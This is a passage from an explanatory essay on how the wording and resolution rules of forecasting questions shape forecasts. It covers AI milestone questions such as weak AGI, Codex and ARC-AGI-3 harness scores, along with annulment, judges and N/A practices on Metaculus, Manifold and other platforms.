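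The way the medians have moved is some evidence that forecasters do read the weak question. If they were going by a general impression of AI, its median date should have moved much earlier as the models improved. Mollick noticed that it had moved later instead. Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, it moved only six weeks earlier, while the general question's median moved more than two and a half years earlier. I would expect this if the weak question's forecasters thought the main obstacle was now whether anyone would build and test a system that fits the rules, rather than AI's ability.

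 Stale forecasts could also hold a median in place, though Metaculus gives recent ones more weight.

The change in forecasts on the general question is harder to interpret. Careful readers who had watched AI improve would predict earlier dates, but so would people who were just reacting to the word "AGI".

Even a perfect forecast of either question could be a poor guide to when we will have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. A question could resolve Yes before then, because the tests are fairly short, and a system might pass them all but still be unable to carry out a project that takes an office worker several weeks. It could also resolve Yes afterwards, if companies automate most office work without building a chatbot that pretends to be human or a robot that can assemble a model car.

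A delay in resolving one question can also affect other forecasts. Metaculus users expect a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. If the count starts when the weak AGI question resolves, a long wait for someone to run a Turing test would shorten the gap even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same.

### The question that Codex settled

Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) attracted 170 forecasters. Their median forecast was 16 November 2026, and the middle half of their probability ran from March 2023 to July 2032. The question resolved as 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median, because of Codex, an OpenAI model that turned English descriptions into short pieces of code.

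The question's dates are easy to mix up. Forecasting opened on 31 December 2016 and closed on 1 January 2020, but the question was not scheduled to resolve until 31 December 2021. The last forecasts therefore came before GPT-3 and 18 months before Codex, so forecasters could not take either model into account.

One possible explanation is that forecasters had a different event in mind. "Programs write programs for us" could describe Codex or software that does most of a programmer's job, and 2026 was a plausible guess for the latter. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

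They may instead have understood the question and underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Those forecasts are much more recent than the Codex ones, but it would be odd if so many groups had erred in the same direction because they misread the fine print.

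Underestimated progress seems more likely to be the main cause, but one question is weak evidence. One answer in four should fall before a well-calibrated forecaster's lower quartile, as this one did. The community prediction had a baseline score of +9.3, slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the available dates. There would be better evidence of misreading if some forecasters had described the wrong event in their comments and had also predicted later dates than everyone else.

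### One benchmark, two scores

Using a benchmark score avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence, but the test conditions still matter. For example, ARC Prize uses two harnesses (software that connects a model to the test) for ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

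In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). That score also came from a run with the adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

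Suppose a question asks whether an OpenAI model will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 1 December 2026. The result depends on the rest of the sentence:

| Wording | Deciding score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| "on any setup that ARC Prize accepts" | 100% | Yes |
| "with ARC Prize's Standard harness" | 70.3% | No |
| No setup named | 100% or 70.3% | Up to the resolver, but probably Yes |

If a question doesn't specify a test setup, its resolution may depend on which source the resolver uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the result to the test setup, and a resolver who agreed might insist on the score from the standard setup.

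In October, a forecaster might have put the chance that the resolver would accept the adapted score, which was already above 90%, at 80%. If the standard score had a 5% chance of passing 90% in time, the right forecast was 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81. Nearly all the uncertainty was about what the resolver would decide, so studying the model more closely would hardly have reduced it.

Smaller details can matter when a score is close to the threshold. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort and 59.3% one setting lower, so whether it passes a 60% threshold depends on the setting. According to Constantin, ARC Prize also revised five metrics after the launch, so the result may also depend on whether a question uses the first published figure or the latest one.

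A question about "the winning score on ARC-AGI-3" would have yet another answer. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on that benchmark with 72.56%, and all the winning entries were open source and could run offline. A forecaster who looked only at the commercial models would expect a much higher score.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That score met the gold-medal standard, and AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction that an AI would achieve gold by 2025 as correct.

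The answer to a stricter question could still have depended on who marked the solutions. Olympiad coordinators marked Google's. OpenAI announced the same score that summer, but former medallists had marked its solutions, so a rule requiring official marking would have counted only Google's result. Time limits matter too. Students get four and a half hours on each of two days, and unless the question sets the same limit for AI, a system that worked on the problems for a week could qualify.

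The resolution of a prediction market on the same event, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, depended on an acknowledgement from Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who had disagreed about how likely the event was. Its terms also included the phrase "before the IMO". Traders argued over how strictly to apply it, and one conceded that on a strict reading the market shouldn't resolve yet. Such a rule makes sense because a system finished after the contest could have trained on the published solutions.

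Another trader worried that one of the two men might say the prediction had come true in spirit but did not meet the bet's exact terms. Someone who was 95% sure of a gold-level score, and 90% sure of a clear acknowledgement given that score, should have forecast about 86%.

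## When the rules fail: annulment, ambiguity and judges' rulings

The formula for converting an event probability into a resolution probability assumed that every question resolves Yes or No. Some have no clear answer, because nobody can establish what happened or because the criteria don't fit it. A platform can then annul the question, count it as a No, ask a judge, or pay both sides something, and each option calls for a different forecast.

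### Metaculus's two unscored outcomes

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without scoring anyone. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports conflict, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question isn't. Until April 2023, Metaculus recorded both as Ambiguous, so the label on an older question doesn't show which problem it had.

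A question can be annulled if it is underspecified, meaning that something happens that its criteria don't cover. A numeric question could presumably fail this way if the answer fell outside the available range, and Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells authors to leave the range open-ended if there is even a small chance of that. A question can also be annulled if one of its assumptions turns out to be false, such as that a data source will keep its methodology. Metaculus also annuls one-sided questions, which can resolve Yes but have no clear way to resolve No.

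The line between ambiguity and annulment is blurry. A question can become Ambiguous when its data source disappears, but Metaculus also lists an organization's failure to provide expected information as a reason for annulment. Neither outcome affects anyone's score, so the distinction makes no difference to forecasters.

Metaculus administrators can clarify open questions, and they can re-resolve a question if the recorded outcome was wrong given the information available at the time. Resolution Councils are for questions that might rank in the top 1% on the site for impact. The council's members pick the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. A forecaster on one of these questions should worry more about how the council's members think than about annulment.

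### How Good Judgment Open handles the same problems

Good Judgment Open calls throwing out a question "voiding". Its question *How many cumulative confirmed cases of COVID-19 will be reported for China* (2022) was to resolve on the figure that Our World in Data showed on 6 July 2022. Then a revision cut China's reported total by about a third, and staff voided the question. They explained on the question's page that they normally treat revisions as part of forecasting, but that this one was extraordinarily large.

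A resolver who read the rules literally could have taken the revised number from the website and scored everyone on it. Staff reasonably decided that this would be unfair, but they set no threshold for future revisions. A forecaster who expects a 15% revision to another dataset still has to guess whether staff would annul the question.

Platforms handle smaller changes with a clarification. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* relied on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes between them. When the site changed its layout, staff added a dated note naming the "Text Arena" table as the one that counted, and the question later resolved as Google. Less than three weeks after that note, Metaculus opened *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall* (2025) on the same leaderboard, and later annulled it. The redesign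 happened before that question opened, so it probably doesn't fully explain the annulment. Still, a question can be annulled on one platform even when a question using the same source resolves normally on another.

### Four rules, four forecasts

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and if it happens, there is a 40% chance that the criteria don't clearly cover it. If it doesn't happen, the answer is a clear No. The chances are then 30% for a clear Yes, 20% for an unclear case and 50% for a clear No.

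| Rule for unclear cases | Calculation | Best forecast or fair price |
|---|---|---|
| They go unscored | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.50) | 37.5% |
| They resolve No | 0.30 | 30% |
| A judge follows the question's intent | 0.30 + 0.20 | 50% |
| A market pays half | 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5 | 40 cents per $1 share |

The first row divides by 0.80 because the forecast doesn't affect the score in the unclear cases, and 30 of every 80 scored cases are a Yes. A market that refunds everyone's money in the unclear cases gives the same answer. A share bought at price *p* is worth 0.30 + 0.20*p* on average, which equals *p* when the price is 37.5 cents.

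The third row assumes a judge who always follows the intent. If the judge would rule Yes in a fraction *j* of the unclear cases, the forecast should be 0.30 + 0.20*j*. If the judge is equally likely to rule either way (*j* = 0.5), the forecast is 40%, the same as with the half payout, but each trader's result depends more on luck.

Leaving unclear cases unscored doesn't always shift the forecast. If 40% of the non-events were unclear too, there would be a 30% chance of a clear Yes and a 30% chance of a clear No, and the best forecast would go back to 50%. So a forecaster should ask whether an unclear result is more likely when the event happens or when it doesn't.

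Voiding can also turn a question into a conditional one. The racehorse Forte dropped out of the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, later disagreed about how a market on whether Forte would win should have resolved. One thought it should have been void, which is common practice in horse betting, and another thought it was clearly a No. If a horse has a 10% chance of dropping out and a 30% chance of winning if it runs, the right forecast is 30% if the market is voided when the horse drops out and 27% if it resolves No.

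### Questions that can't resolve No

The hypothetical question "Did a foreign government secretly pay a US senator in 2024?" would resolve Yes if a payment were proved. Nothing could prove that no payment took place, so without a deadline and a default answer, the only alternative to Yes is annulment.

The question is then scored only if it resolves Yes, so the best forecast is as close to 100% as the site allows. Suppose the chance of proof emerging is 5%. On Metaculus's baseline score, someone who forecasts 99% gets about +99 if proof emerges and nothing if it doesn't, an average of +5. Someone who honestly forecasts 5% gets −332 if proof emerges, an average of −17. If everyone understood this, the community prediction would be 99% even though almost nobody expected the event.

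Metaculus says that failing to annul one-sided questions creates bad incentives. By that reasoning, it should annul them even when evidence for a Yes turns up, because rewarding people who forecast 99% would teach everyone to do the same on similar questions. Annulment is hard on anyone who made a good forecast, so the better remedy is to include a default outcome, such as "resolves No if no court has found that a payment took place by 2030".

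People can also create this problem on purpose. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay on Manifold, dreev imagines someone who opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and puts all their money on Yes. The creator collects if aliens land, and otherwise starts a debate about what "aliens" meant and proposes refunding everyone, which Manifold calls resolving N/A.

Ordinary traders can try the same thing. A commenter on the essay describes someone who notices an ambiguity, bets on the more profitable reading without asking, and demands an N/A if the ruling goes against them. Suppose they pay 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if the creator accepts their reading, and there is a 10% chance of that. On average, they make 8 cents a share if they can always get a refund and lose 10 cents if they can't.

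The option to resolve a market N/A can distort its price even when everyone is honest. In another of dreev's examples, you open a market on whether you would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and promise to resolve it N/A if the market persuades you not to buy one. A trader who thinks you'd hate it has no reason to bet No, because they only get their money back if they're right and you don't buy it, but they lose money if they're wrong. The price stays too high, and you may buy a headset the traders knew you'd regret.

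### Should the text or the intent decide?

Metaculus follows the text of a question because this is fairer to forecasters, who agreed to those rules. But people who read a forecast want an answer about what the question was meant to cover. For example, a question intended to forecast COVID-19 infections in early 2020 could easily have become a forecast of how quickly governments rolled out tests.

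One advocate of giving more weight to a question's intent draws a comparison with accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules, which are predictable but encourage people to look for loopholes. International accounting relies more on general principles, which are harder to evade but depend on trusting whoever applies them. The advocate would like forecasting sites to state their principles openly and use a question's intent to settle ambiguities.

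A question on whether the US Senate will pass H.R. 2280, a gun-control bill, is precise, but it resolves No if the same provisions pass inside another bill. A question on whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280" is closer to what readers care about but much harder to resolve.

Even this advocate agrees that intent shouldn't change the resolution when the wording is clear. But they also want a resolver to switch sources if the one named in the criteria is discontinued and recommends a successor, even though the wording in such a case may have been clear. A commenter pointed out that people disagree about what is clear. The commenter also thought that uncertainty about rulings does more harm than the occasional wrong result, and had lost confidence in Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria of a market on the US election.

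Precise rules can also cause problems. A reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points to a Kalshi contract on US student debt that cost many traders money, and says that Metaculus questions quite often resolve against the fairly clear answer because of a technicality. Gil suggests that when a tight specification seems likely to miss the point, a vaguer question with a trusted judge may be better. That seems right for a small group whose members know the judge, but it is riskier for a public market with thousands of strangers.

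### The costs of voiding and of judges

When a question is voided, forecasters get nothing for the research they have done, and Gil notes that this prospect may keep them from starting. On Manifold, resolving a question N/A also takes back the profits of people who had already sold their shares. Manifold has since announced that creators would lose the option in most cases, to limit abuse connected with those lost profits.

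A refund can be especially costly for someone who trades across several markets. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 40 cents on one site and No on the same event at 50 cents on another, which should guarantee $1 for 90 cents. If the event happens but the first site voids its market, the trader gets the 40 cents back and loses the 50 cents spent on No.

Gil argues that if judges' rulings are hard to predict, cautious forecasters may stay away, as may those who would rather think about the world than about a judge. A corrupt judge could also bet on the market and then rule in their own favour. Gil didn't think this was a big problem in 2021, and expected competition between platforms to keep it in check.

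Publishing past rulings makes judges easier to predict. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* collects interpretations for cases that a market's criteria don't fully cover, though it warns that they may change. It also reports that voters may settle a market early when the price is near 99.8%. In those cases, voters rely partly on a price that reflects traders' predictions of the vote.

Forecasters could insure themselves against invalid questions if they could bet that a question would prove invalid. Augur, a prediction market built on the Ethereum blockchain, sells contracts that pay out in that case. People can also use the price of these contracts to spot and avoid badly written questions. But an early version of Augur attracted scammers who wrote invalid questions to profit from them.

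Gil describes a gentler option for a flawed question that is still open. The platform can close it early, score it later under its original rules, and launch a corrected version alongside. Nobody loses their work, but anyone who misunderstood the original still gets a bad score.

dreev prefers to resolve unclear cases to a probability. If something three-quarters happened, the creator can declare it 75% Yes and pay Yes shares 75 cents. A comment on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* extends this to a creator who disappears before ruling on a question that depended on their opinion. The resolver should then estimate how likely the creator was to say Yes, because "we don't know" is different from "not applicable".

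This preserves people's work and removes the incentive to lobby for a refund. It also rewards honest forecasting, since the best price is the average of the possible payouts. But someone has to pick the number, and traders who would have argued over Yes or No can argue over 60% or 80% instead. Using the final market price avoids that argument but, as dreev admits, tempts traders to manipulate the price. Yes-or-no questions on Metaculus can't be partially resolved.

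dreev allows for exceptions. Voiding is fine if the creator announced the condition in advance, as in "resolves N/A if either candidate dies", or if an error in the criteria makes every other outcome unfair. dreev's test for the remaining cases is whether the ambiguity was equally likely however things turned out. That matches the arithmetic above, where voiding left the forecast at 50% only when both sides were equally prone to confusion.

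### Russian troops in Kyiv

Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* drew 760 forecasters and resolved as Ambiguous. Russian forces had reached the outskirts in February 2022, and Ukraine reported fighting small Russian groups inside the city. By early April the Russians had withdrawn from the area. People could easily disagree about whether troops had "entered". Metaculus had only one label for unscored questions then, so "Ambiguous" doesn't show whether the problem lay in the reports or the criteria.

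Forecasters may have been answering different questions well before that. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) found the Metaculus question at 92% and a near-copy on another site, Insight, at 52%. The only difference it found was that Insight required two media sources and Metaculus one. The column expressed doubt that there was a 40% chance of troops entering a capital city and only one outlet reporting it. Disagreement about whether troops had already entered the city could explain the gap better than disagreement about the war.

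The final community prediction was 25%. In May, Metaculus also asked whether the Kyiv question would resolve ambiguously, the kind of side question Gil had suggested a year earlier. Its 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%. Ambiguous results aren't scored, so forecasters on the main question may have been estimating the chance of Yes assuming the question resolved Yes or No. If they were, and they also put the chance of ambiguity at 50%, their 25% meant only a 12.5% chance of a recorded Yes, which few readers would have realized.

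None of the alternatives would have pleased everyone. Under a literal reading, a handful of soldiers in a suburb might have been enough for a Yes. A judge following the intent would first have had to decide whether the author cared about any incursion or only a serious assault on the capital. To resolve the question partially, the judge would have had to put a number on that same choice. Leaving the question unscored spared forecasters who had been at 92% a bad score and gave no credit to those who had correctly expected the attack to fail. The case also fails dreev's test, because this confusion could arise only if Russian troops got close to the city.

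### Two annulled questions about AI

LordNPython (2023) asked when a free and public AI would be able to write working programs of 50,000 or more lines. The question opened in June 2023 and could have stayed open until 2050, but Metaculus annulled it in June 2024. The median forecast from its 38 forecasters was July 2026.

Under Metaculus's definition, annulment indicates a problem with the question rather than doubt about what AI could do. The title alone has several possible flaws. A program can run and still be full of bugs, a model might succeed once in a hundred attempts, and "free" could include a trial with a daily limit. A similar question, on whether AI will reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, stood at 95% with 237 forecasters. "Reliably" and "bug-free" could be just as ambiguous, so some of the remaining uncertainty may be about how the resolver will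 interpret them.

Metaculus also annulled a 2025 question about an AI placing a Starbucks order. One Astral Codex Ten reader, who had called it their favourite question of the year, regretted the annulment. A resolver would need to know whether a person may enter the payment details and whether an order through a delivery app counts, even though ordering coffee sounds far easier to check than 50,000 lines of code. Following the question's intent would help only if the author had decided what the order was supposed to demonstrate. If an AI had publicly placed an order almost entirely by itself, dreev's partial resolution might have worked well.

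Closing the coding question early and opening a more precise version would have been the better fix. A partial resolution makes little sense for a date that nobody thinks has arrived.

### How often questions fail

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. The researchers, who work at FutureSearch, built a system in which AI agents research the news, write forecasting questions and check each other's drafts. It turned 2,500 pieces of text into 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 passed the checks. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the system's questions are verifiable and unambiguous, which they say is better than Metaculus.

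The 96% comes from a random sample of 100 questions, which an expert forecaster resolved by hand. The expert thought three should be annulled. Bosse and colleagues combined that count with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, which gives an estimated failure rate of (3 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) = 3.9%. Their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate.

The comparison also favours the system because its questions all resolved within about three months of being written, whereas many on Metaculus run for years and have more time to go wrong. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions before the outcomes were known, they rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The system is clearly good at writing questions, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is better than Metaculus.

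All three failures in the sample were caused by missing data. A US government shutdown stopped one source from collecting it, and in the other two cases the accepted sources didn't publish the figures. The AI resolver caught only one of these failures and recorded a Yes or No for the others. It annulled five of all 1,499 questions. Its Gemini 3 Pro agents would have annulled none, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. With such a resolver, a forecaster should put little weight on annulment and more on what a quick web search would seem to show.

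With a human resolver, the 8% figure gives a sense of how much annulment can matter on a typical question. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and the question has an 8% chance of being annulled. If every annulment would come from cases where the event happens, the best forecast is 0.22 ÷ 0.92, or 24%. If they would all come from cases where it doesn't, the best forecast is 0.30 ÷ 0.92, or 33%. Most questions will fall somewhere between, and a forecaster who can't tell which outcome is more likely to lead to annulment can stay at 30%.
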